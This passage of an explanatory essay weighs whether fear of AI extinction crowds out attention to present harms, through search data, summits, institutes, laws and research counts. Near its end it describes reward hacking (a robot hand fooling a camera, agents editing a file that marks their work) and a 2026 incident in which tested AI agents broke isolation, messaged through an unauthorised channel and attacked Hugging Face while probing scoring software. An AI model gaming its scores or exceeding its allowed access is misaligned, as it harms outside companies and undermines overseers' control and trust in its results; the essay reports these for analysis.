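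Searches for "copyright" increased more than searches for any other topic, but according to the model they would have increased even more without the interest in existential risk. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because most people who search for "copyright" are probably thinking of songs, films or their own photographs. The negative effect on searches for "AI ethics" is more relevant to the dispute, but it is very small.

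The result for Bender may have arisen because journalists writing about extinction often wanted a critic to quote, and readers then looked her up because she was a leading critic of the pause letter whom they had seen quoted. This brought her extra attention, but readers who learned only that she disagreed with Hinton did not necessarily learn anything about the exploitation of workers. Searches for "algorithmic bias" are better evidence of interest in a present harm, and the estimate for those is positive, though the true value could be zero.

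All these estimates depend on the unobserved causes being independent of one another, which the analysis describes as unlikely. A televised interview in which one guest discusses both bias and extinction would increase searches for both, and the model would wrongly attribute the interest in bias to interest in existential risk. As a check, the analysis applied the model to well-known safety researchers, who should gain from interest in existential risk. Stuart Russell gained 0.3 standard deviations, but Eliezer Yudkowsky gained only 0.1, although he had called for an end to AI development in *Time* that spring. Paul Christiano, who is less famous, lost 0.1. A method that finds so little effect on Yudkowsky could easily miss a modest loss for bias.

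The analysis also counted followers on Twitter, now X. Several AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before it. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, known for criticising the power of technology companies, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. These numbers make it hard to believe that talk of extinction silenced its critics. They are weaker evidence about concern for present harms, since a public quarrel can attract followers to both sides without making them care about the credit decisions or working conditions that started it.

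The experiments can show causation but took place in an artificial setting, while the search data reflect real behavior but leave its cause uncertain. Neither provides good evidence of a large loss of concern about present harms. A small loss is still possible, particularly in the share of attention these harms receive, which the search data cannot measure because they compare each topic only with its own usual level.

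### How long the fear lasts

The public's interest in extinction may also be too brief to displace much concern about present harms. After the spring of 2023, searches for existential risk from AI fell back towards their earlier level, while searches for several present harms continued to rise. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation. It blames several psychological barriers: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction with their own lives, whereas a parent can easily picture a child's face in a deepfake.

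Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public over AI, so they have no incentive to exaggerate the failure of earlier campaigns, though they have one to promote a different approach. They wrote in November 2025, before the open disputes of 2026 over slowing AI development. If they are right, warnings about extinction probably have little lasting effect on concern about present harms.

A few weeks of headlines about extinction would hardly change what most people think about AI bias, but they could still do damage if they came while a minister was deciding what to put on a summit's agenda.

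## Government attention: agendas, institutes and laws

Crowding out is more plausible in government than in public opinion, because a summit has a fixed number of sessions, a parliament sits for a limited number of days, and a few ministers and officials decide how to fill them. A civil servant who spends a month preparing a session on loss of control can't spend that month on fraud. Members of the public can start worrying about extinction while still worrying about fraud.

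Governments can also increase the total money and attention available, for example by holding an extra summit or founding an institute. To find out whether fear of superintelligence has displaced anything, one has to check what was dropped in each decision and what replaced it. This is easier than reconstructing a donor's plans because agendas, remits and laws are public, but these documents rarely show what ministers would otherwise have done.

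### The critics' case

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2023) attacked the editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, quoting its main claim about regulation, that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Presumably, legislators who fear a future machine that only its makers understand will turn to those makers for advice and leave alone the products already on sale.

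Meredith Whittaker said in the same month that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem that regulation needs to solve. In October, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her version is the easiest to test, because if she is right, governments will do less about present harms.

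Price replied that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also thought the same institutions should govern both kinds of risk. His reply is a reasonable answer to editors who want people to stop talking about extinction, but it doesn't answer Buolamwini. A legislature could accept Price's principle and still take time away from a bill on biased algorithms to work on extinction risk.

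In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argued that Britain's AI Safety Summit and the Hiroshima process, a series of talks on AI among the G7 countries, gave priority to speculative catastrophes and drew attention away from documented harms. Their review of 167 papers, which sorted risks and harms into 14 categories, is good evidence that governments had plenty of present harms to deal with. But they surveyed academic papers, not government agendas, and their search ended in October 2023, before the summit took place. They did not measure whether either event made governments do less about those harms.

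### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the first major American measure since the warnings of that spring. It required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests with the government. It also told agencies to deal with fraud, privacy, job loss and discrimination in housing, hiring and public benefits, which suggests that the warnings had not pushed present harms aside. Buolamwini called the order "quite comprehensive".

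An executive order can be any length, but agency staff had limited time to carry this one out. Biden could assign them more work but couldn't increase their agencies' funding without Congress. In April 2024 the White House reported that agencies had met all the deadlines in the first 180 days, and it listed guidance on tenant-screening algorithms among the results. This was the government's account of its own performance, but it contains no sign that work on powerful models delayed work on discrimination.

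Extinction was also a small part of the Senate's discussions of AI. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI in the autumn of 2023. One was about "doomsday scenarios", and others covered workers, elections, privacy and copyright.

Both causes therefore advanced together in Washington in 2023 and were set back when President Trump repealed Biden's order in January 2025. A few weeks later, the journalist Scott Nover reported that the administration was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 recently hired staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency Biden had asked to set safety standards for AI.

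### The summit at Bletchley Park

Britain's AI Safety Summit opened on 1 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, with room for only about 100 participants. Weeks earlier, critics had asked the organisers to look beyond "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*.

According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the organisers concentrated on misuse and loss of control because these dangers needed urgent international discussion. They thought existing international forums and national policies were better places to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation, and they did not want to duplicate that work.

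Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of AI on society, according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The first three can fairly be called extreme risks, but the roundtable on misuse discussed cyberattacks and biological weapons, which don't require superintelligence. Only one roundtable was clearly about loss of control, and the one on leaps in capability was partly relevant to it.

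Participants in the session on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system able to escape human oversight, though they thought a pause in some development might be suitable. In the session on society, participants wanted governments to make better use of existing tools, for instance by clarifying how privacy and liability rules apply to AI. In its chair's statement, the UK government called misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", but also reported substantive discussion of wider effects on society.

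Bletchley is the best example of displacement, because a session on loss of control took a place that a session on bias could have had. But the summit was held because of fear of the most powerful models, so without that fear there would probably have been no summit, rather than a summit on bias. Britain also had no bill on algorithmic bias to lose. The government had already decided, in a white paper of March 2023, to let existing regulators apply general principles to AI without new legislation. The paper came out only a week after the letter calling for a pause, far too soon for the letter to have shaped it.

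The organisers' reason for leaving out bias was partly sound. The Council of Europe, one of the forums they named, adopted a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024, and Britain signed it that September. The promise of action at home was weaker, since it amounted largely to the white paper. There is also some merit in using an international meeting to deal with dangers that no country can handle alone, such as a runaway system or an engineered virus. But Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, depend on a worldwide supply of labour and materials. A government can't do much by itself about the pay of data workers abroad, so there was a good case for including that subject too.

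### What replaced extinction at Paris

If talk of extinction was keeping present harms off the agenda, those harms should have received more attention when governments lost interest in extinction. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was a test of this. France had broadened the programme, and about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered jobs and the environment as well as safety.

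The social questions therefore gained some space. But the declaration was not binding, and two of the most important governments refused to sign it. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States and Britain stayed out, and that the American vice president, JD Vance, called for less regulation at the summit. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did not cover national security enough. According to Axios (2025), Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety", and staff of the American AI Safety Institute were not invited. President Macron, the host, promoted €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

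Much of the attention that extinction lost at Paris thus went to investment and competition between countries. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the shift away from existential risk, arguing that policymakers have limited resources and should devote most of them to more urgent problems. This argument assumes that the resources will go to those problems, which happened only in part at Paris. The paper also relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, and developments in 2026 have made that claim much harder to defend.

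Governments have since returned to the subject. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. AI agents had broken into real computer systems that summer, a harm that would be hard to call speculative.

### Britain's institute drops bias

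Three days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said in the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This narrowed its original remit. Computer Weekly reported that when Rishi Sunak announced the institute in October 2023, he promised it would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks.

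Bias lost its place on the institute's agenda, mainly to crime and national security. Kyle wanted the institute to focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he gave it a new team to research criminal misuse. All of these are AI threats other than superintelligence, and fraud and images of child abuse are present harms. The change therefore moved attention from one present harm to others, at a time when governments had become less interested in existential risk.

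Kyle (2025) did raise loss of control ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that the institute couldn't ignore the possibility that some risks would come "from the models themselves". He presented this as a future danger, after a much longer account of weapons and crime.

In the same announcement, though, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had never done much work on bias and so had little to give up in 2025.

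That makes the decisions of 2023 more important. In April of that year Hogarth wrote an essay for the *Financial Times* calling on companies to slow the race to "God-like AI", and two months later Sunak's government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the institute. A critic could reasonably conclude that fear of superintelligence influenced which risks the institute studied, whatever Sunak promised. But, as with the summit, there might have been no institute without that fear. The critic would have to show that ministers would otherwise have set up a body of similar size to study bias, and nothing in the policy of early 2023 suggests they would.

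The loss still worried people who work on present harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, as "deeply concerned". Kyle wrote in his letter that his own department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. But that scheme offered innovators only up to £400,000 when it opened in 2023, while the AI Security Institute's planned budget for 2025/26 was £66 million.

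Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, dissolved the department and merged much of it into the business department, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The institute moves to the Cabinet Office and online safety moves to the culture department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet. This puts security research closer to the prime minister than before. Work on bias could suffer in such a reorganisation even if no minister decides to cut it.

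In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attended Cabinet, announced plans to improve cyber defences and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Some of these measures would help against a system that escaped control, but the part already under way was ordinary computer security.

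### The American institute loses both causes

In the United States, party politics had a more direct effect. In early 2025 NIST issued new instructions to the outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, notes that NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The wording followed an order Trump signed that January.

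The administration removed "AI safety" from the list at the same time as fairness, because it associated both terms with its predecessor and saw them as obstacles to American companies. If superintelligence had displaced fairness, "AI safety" would have stayed. The word "bias" remained but changed meaning, because the administration was more concerned about models that expressed progressive opinions than about models that refused women credit.

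In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the center would study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A demonstrable risk is one that testers can show in an existing system, so a biased hiring tool should qualify easily, while a future superintelligence should not. But Lutnick's examples were all about security, so the standard alone can't explain why he left out bias. About a year later the consortium of companies and researchers attached to NIST also dropped "safety" from its name, and The National (2026) reported that it would concentrate on innovation and adoption.

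The center has since been renamed to include "super intelligence", but this doesn't mean that it has made loss of control its priority. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" wherever they had said "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *Beth Puchek Named CPSC Chief AI Officer* reports that the acting chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission used the term while discussing an official who would help the agency use AI tools. Counts of the term in American government documents after that month will therefore greatly overestimate official interest in the danger.

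The center's resources are a better guide. In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the center had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Such a weak center can hardly have taken much official attention from bias.

### Laws on powerful models and laws on present harms

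Legislation is the most important test of Buolamwini's claim, because a law can outlast a summit or a minister. The table compares what several legislatures and governments did about the most powerful models with what they did about present harms.

| Place | Rules for the most powerful models | Rules on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 | Duties for high-risk uses postponed to December 2027 and August 2028; new bans on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on child abuse material |
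| Britain | Bill promised in 2024; none by October 2026 | Creating sexual deepfakes of adults without consent made a crime in 2025 |
| US Congress | No law in 2025 | Law on intimate images, including deepfakes, in May 2025 |
| California | Law signed in September 2025 | Laws on companion chatbots and deepfake pornography signed in October 2025; bill on employment decisions vetoed |
| New York | Law signed in December 2025, with effect from 2027 | Safeguards for users of companion chatbots in force from November 2025 |
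| Colorado | None in 2025 | Law against discrimination by AI postponed in August 2025 |

The European Union can enforce AI rules that cover loss of control before its main rules on biased decisions apply, which looks at first like a clear case of displacement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control among them. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The part of the law that deals most directly with biased decisions sets stricter duties for companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, lending and education. Those duties were due to start in the same month, but were postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

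When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it gave different reasons: the technical standards companies needed were late, some member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the duties, and going ahead anyway would raise costs. It presented the proposal as part of a larger effort to simplify digital rules and make European companies more competitive. Large companies had been asking for a pause since the summer.

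The two sets of rules also depend on mostly different people. European standards bodies were writing the standards for high-risk uses, while outside experts drafted the code for general-purpose models. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, and the Commission enforces the rules on models. The two could still compete for Commission staff, because the Commission also had to write guidance on high-risk uses. It missed its February 2026 deadline for that guidance, but there is no good evidence that work on powerful models caused the delay.

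Both causes advanced in the EU AI Act's earlier history. The first draft, from 2021, already contained the duties for high-risk uses, and negotiators kept these duties while adding rules for general-purpose models over the next two years. Lawmakers then gave present harms less priority, mainly for economic reasons, although the law that postponed the high-risk duties also added the bans on abusive images.

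In California, the balance between the two causes changed from one year to the next. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks. In 2025, he signed a law that requires the largest developers to report serious incidents and publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, including a model escaping its developer's control. Two weeks later, he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

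Newsom vetoed the employment bill because he thought it would require notices even from businesses that used harmless tools, and because the state's privacy agency had just finished its own rules on automated decisions. He did not have to give up this bill to sign the one on extinction risk, since the legislature had found time to pass both. He also signed laws on companion chatbots and deepfake pornography in the same month as the veto.

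A count of state laws, though crude, also shows that legislators were concerned with more than extinction. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted about 100 measures on AI in 2025. California and New York appear to have been the only states that year to pass a law mainly about catastrophic risks from the most powerful models. The count is crude because it gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that forbids discrimination.

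Britain has passed a law against a present AI harm but none against loss of control, the risk it invited other countries to discuss. This is almost the opposite of what critics feared. The government promised in July 2024 to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but in October 2026 Narayan was still examining stronger legal protections. By then, Parliament had made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent.

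Colorado's law would have protected people from AI discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In August 2025 legislators moved its start from February to June 2026, after the governor and technology companies complained about the burden on business. Colorado had no competing law on superintelligence that could explain the delay.

Congress nearly stopped the states from acting on either cause, for the same economic reasons. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Safety groups and civil rights organisations both campaigned against the ban, which would have covered rules on powerful models and on hiring. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Trump returned to the idea in December, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

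## Researchers, and work that serves both causes

The competition for researchers between superintelligence research and work on other AI threats depends on how many people could switch between the two and how much of the work serves both.

### How many people work on each

Nobody has counted both groups by the same method. A September 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time equivalents at organisations that work on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. It leaves out university researchers who study safety without using the label, but includes staff of the Ada Lovelace Institute and AI Now, which mostly study present harms. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

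Published researchers are easier to compare. In the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller examined, 9,634 people wrote only on safety, 7,264 only on ethics and 3,792 on both. These figures are much larger than the staff count because they include every student who co-wrote a single paper. They omit ethics researchers who publish in law or sociology journals, and safety researchers who publish only online. Still, the ratio of safety-only to ethics-only researchers is about four to three, so they are much more evenly divided than foundation money is.

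Research on AI safety has recently grown very fast. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to classify every paper at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Their share of all papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

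Research on present harms probably grew more slowly. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, leading conferences accepted 1,278 papers on "responsible AI" in 2024, up from 992 in 2023. But that category includes safety as well as fairness and privacy, and the LessWrong analysis found 269 more safety papers in 2024 than in 2023, almost as many as the whole increase of 286. The two counts use different definitions and cover different conferences, so they can only be compared roughly, but work on fairness and privacy may have grown very little that year. That would be consistent with safety research crowding out other work, though fairness research might have levelled off anyway.

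### What the new safety researchers would otherwise do

Viktoriya Krakovna argued in 2018 that the two causes had separate funders, and she made a similar argument about researchers. She thought people who care mainly about social justice would tend to choose algorithmic bias, while those who care mainly about the long-term future would tend to choose superintelligence. She called the "brain drain" into advanced safety research negligible so far. That was plausible when the field was tiny, but she had no data on careers, and the number of safety papers has since grown about a hundredfold.

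In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Even if the analysis missed some links, most of the growth came from researchers outside the safety community's own institutions. These conferences are mainly for people who try to make AI more capable, so if the newcomers hadn't taken up safety, many would probably have done that rather than work on bias.

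However, researchers who already worry about AI's effects on society are more likely to switch to safety research than those who don't, so fairness research could lose more people than its small share of machine learning suggests. A survey could settle this by asking new safety researchers what they worked on before and what their second choice would have been.

The supply of researchers can also grow. MATS, a fellowship that trains new safety researchers, led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation. If its fellows would otherwise have studied physics or worked in banking, the programme takes nobody from work on other AI threats.

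### Which risks AI researchers want to prioritise

Surveys of AI researchers show broad support for more safety work but provide little evidence about which other work they would reduce to make room for it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports answers collected in autumn 2019 from 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Sixty-eight per cent thought the field should give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. Only 15 per cent described themselves as very familiar with AI safety.

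The question defined safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Someone who had never thought about superintelligence could easily want more of that. Part of the increase since 2016 may also come from different definitions.

Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey, asked 2,778 AI researchers similar questions in late 2023. About 70 per cent wanted safety to have a higher priority. More than half thought misinformation, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. Many researchers evidently worry about both kinds of threat. But respondents to these surveys did not have to divide a fixed budget or a fixed number of researchers between the two, and most people invited did not reply.

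### Learning from human feedback

Much of what conferences count as safety research is about systems already on sale. In the LessWrong analysis, about four-fifths of the safety papers are on interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or safeguards. Alignment training includes learning from human feedback, the method that turned language models into usable chatbots.

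People first compare two of the model's answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is about 73 per cent. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices, then trains the original model to give answers with high scores.

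Training models on human feedback helps with some present harms. In 2022, OpenAI reported that models trained this way produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. They did not do significantly better on two tests of bias. Stanford HAI found that two later models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, still associated negative words with Black people more often and favoured men for leadership roles, even though their developers had tried to prevent openly biased answers.

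The method appeals to superintelligence researchers because people don't have to write down exactly what they want, which the owner of the vacuum cleaner failed to do correctly. But people can reward only what they see. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because, from that angle, it appeared to be holding the ball. Someone looking from the side would have noticed. There may be no such easy check on a system that writes a million lines of code or plans a company's strategy.

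Research on how people can supervise work they can't judge is mostly for systems more capable than today's, though it would also help a doctor who relies on a model's diagnosis. Research on whose preferences to collect is more useful against present harms. If the people who compare a model's answers are mostly young and American, better supervision will only make the model fit young Americans' preferences more closely.

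### Reading a model's internal workings

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One simple tool is a probe, a small classifier that tests whether they contain a particular piece of information.

In the credit card case, auditors could run the bank's model on applicants whose sex they know and record the model's internal numbers. They would then train a probe to predict each applicant's sex from those numbers and test it on new applicants. If the probe succeeds even though the application form never mentions sex, the model has probably inferred it from other data, such as shopping habits. The auditors would then need to alter those numbers and see whether the credit limit changes, because the probe can't show whether the model uses the information.

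Safety researchers follow nearly the same steps to look for deception. They give a model true and false statements, train a probe to tell them apart, and hope it will later reveal when the model's answer contradicts its own internal information. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that a probe for truth may instead have learned to detect something simpler, such as the word "not". This failure matters for both causes, because an auditor's probe for sex might likewise have learned to detect part-time work.

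The woman who was refused the higher limit needs a reason she can check and act on. A map of the network's internal connections, showing how its parts combine to produce an answer, would usually be useless to someone in her position. Ethics researchers have studied explanations that are useless to the people who receive them, while safety researchers have put more effort into such maps. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that ethics researchers have not yet widely adopted these mapping methods.

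### Testing for flawed objectives

Developers train a system to get a high score, but the score never measures exactly what they want. To test for a mismatch, researchers write down the real goal separately from the score. They look for cases where a high score might not mean the goal was met, run the system on them, and measure directly how well it meets the goal. If it scores high but does poorly on the goal, they change the training objective and test again with new cases, since the system might otherwise just learn to pass the old ones.

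In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues exposed racial bias this way in a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a substitute for medical need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier. The researchers found this by comparing its scores with direct measures of illness. They calculated that a correction would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

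The healthcare program did not look for the flaw in its objective, but a more capable system may look for flaws in its own. Testers can check for this by giving an AI agent a programming task with a loophole, such as leaving the file that marks its work where the agent can edit it. If the agent edits the file, a real system has behaved like the vacuum cleaner. Good behaviour is less conclusive, because the agent may have recognised the test or missed a loophole that a better system would find.

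This kind of testing doesn't help when the objective is what the user wants, as when a con artist uses software to clone voices. It also helps little when a hospital has chosen the right goal but has hardly any data on some of its patients.

### The objection that safety sells

Critics point out that safety methods also make products more attractive. The clearest example is OpenAI's use of human feedback to train models, a method that safety researchers had helped to develop. In the company's 2022 tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT used the same method later that year.

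If companies would have paid for such work anyway, a donor who pays for it achieves little. The donor may even speed up AI development, which would worsen present harms and bring superintelligence closer. Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model.

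The objection is strong against research that improves how helpful or reliable a model seems, but weaker elsewhere. For example, a study showing that a bank's model discriminates doesn't help the bank sell credit cards. Companies also seem to publish safety results selectively. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), almost all leading developers reported results on common tests of ability. Of the models reviewed, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the report's chosen tests for bias, security, truthfulness and similar concerns. The companies also test their models privately, as the report notes, but outsiders can't compare those results.

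Work for one cause can even damage the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention methods for reducing toxic language that made models less fair to marginalised groups. They also mention a mathematical proof that training a system both to resist attacks and to protect privacy is harder than training it to do only one of these. The label "AI safety" is therefore a poor guide to which present harms a grant will reduce, because a project may help both causes or help one at the expense of the other.

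### Arguments against dividing near-term from long-term risks

Several researchers have concluded that it is a mistake to divide superintelligence from other AI threats. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that three changes would help with both kinds of risk. The AI community should value benefit to society above technical achievement for its own sake, researchers should do more technical work on safety, and governments should acquire the expertise to make good policy. His example of technical work was preventing harmful side effects, which matters both for a drone meant to attack terrorists without killing civilians and for a superintelligence meant to trade shares without attacking people.

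In 2018 Baum proposed replacing the two factions with people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. He thought advocates should often emphasise near-term AI, because more researchers and officials care about it. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that decisions about current systems also shape later ones, since early laws and habits are hard to change.

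In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects will be felt and how long they will last, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. For example, a virus that terrorists designed with an existing model could do extreme damage, but nobody knows how likely such an attack is. Calling this threat near-term or long-term leaves out at least one of these facts.

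Present AI might also make an existential catastrophe more likely without becoming superintelligent. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that raises the probability of such a catastrophe or weakens the response to it. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggest that competition over AI could make such a war more likely and lead countries to neglect safety. They also describe how surveillance gives governments more power over citizens, which would matter greatly if it let a dictatorship become permanent.

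These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis and don't estimate how large their effects are. Almost any serious social problem could be called a risk factor, since it makes societies a little less able to cope with the next crisis. Someone who wants to reduce existential risk would still have to ask whether a dollar spent on work about surveillance reduces it more than one spent on control.

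A new classification also doesn't resolve the main disagreements. The four questions help people see that they disagree about certainty, for example, but don't settle how much certainty to require. Ethics researchers usually want evidence of documented harm, while superintelligence researchers accept arguments about systems that don't exist yet, because by the time there is direct evidence it may be too late to act. The two groups also disagree about how much the interests of future people should count. Roytburg and Miller add a complaint from the engineering side, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too vague to build into a model.

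### How far the literatures overlap

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers to find out whether AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large databases up to 1 November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to the final set. The most common of the eight types of risk they identified was noise and outliers, meaning errors caused by faulty or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk.

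The result partly reflects the search. One of the three safety terms was "robust", so papers on classifying blurred images could qualify. The review also left out most preprints and all posts on the online forums where much of the discussion of superintelligence happens. The result shows that much research under a broad definition of safety concerns ordinary failures, but not what the people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly do.

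For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from conferences, research groups and individual authors. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both scales counted as "disengaged".

| Relation to the other field | Papers |
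|---|---|
| Disengaged | 95.4% |
| Combines ideas without discussing the other field in depth | 72 papers |
| Discusses the other field and combines ideas | 59 papers |
| Discusses the other field mainly to reject its approach | 32 papers |

Most papers have no reason to discuss another field, so the figure of 95.4 per cent does not necessarily show a schism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they measure it by what a paper leaves out. A study of blurred images may leave out ethics only because its subject does not call for it. Their scoring is also uncertain. They checked 272 papers themselves, and their scores at first agreed only moderately with the language model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement is a weaker check.

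Open hostility was rare in both fields, though 1.48 per cent of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach, compared with 0.34 per cent of safety papers. The two fields overlapped most often on human values. About a quarter of the 59 papers that combined the fields in depth dealt with reward models and similar methods, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with resistance to attacks, but none of the 59 did. Researchers who engage with both fields therefore mostly discuss which values a system should follow, and rarely do technical work that both sides could use.

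Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authors points to a similar but modest separation. It offers only weak evidence that the links between the fields are unusually fragile. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cuts to zero the share of shortest routes that run through the top 1 per cent of authors, but the same happens when labels are assigned at random. Any network with a few very busy authors would be about as fragile.

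### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

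This was a present harm, since the agents attacked a real company's computers. Strictly, it also belongs among the other AI threats, because the agents were not superintelligent. Yet superintelligence researchers had warned for years about this combination of behaviors, in which a system pursues a score, treats the limits on its access as obstacles, and looks for flaws in how people measure its success. The usual division would count the damage as one of the other AI threats but most of the relevant research as work on superintelligence.

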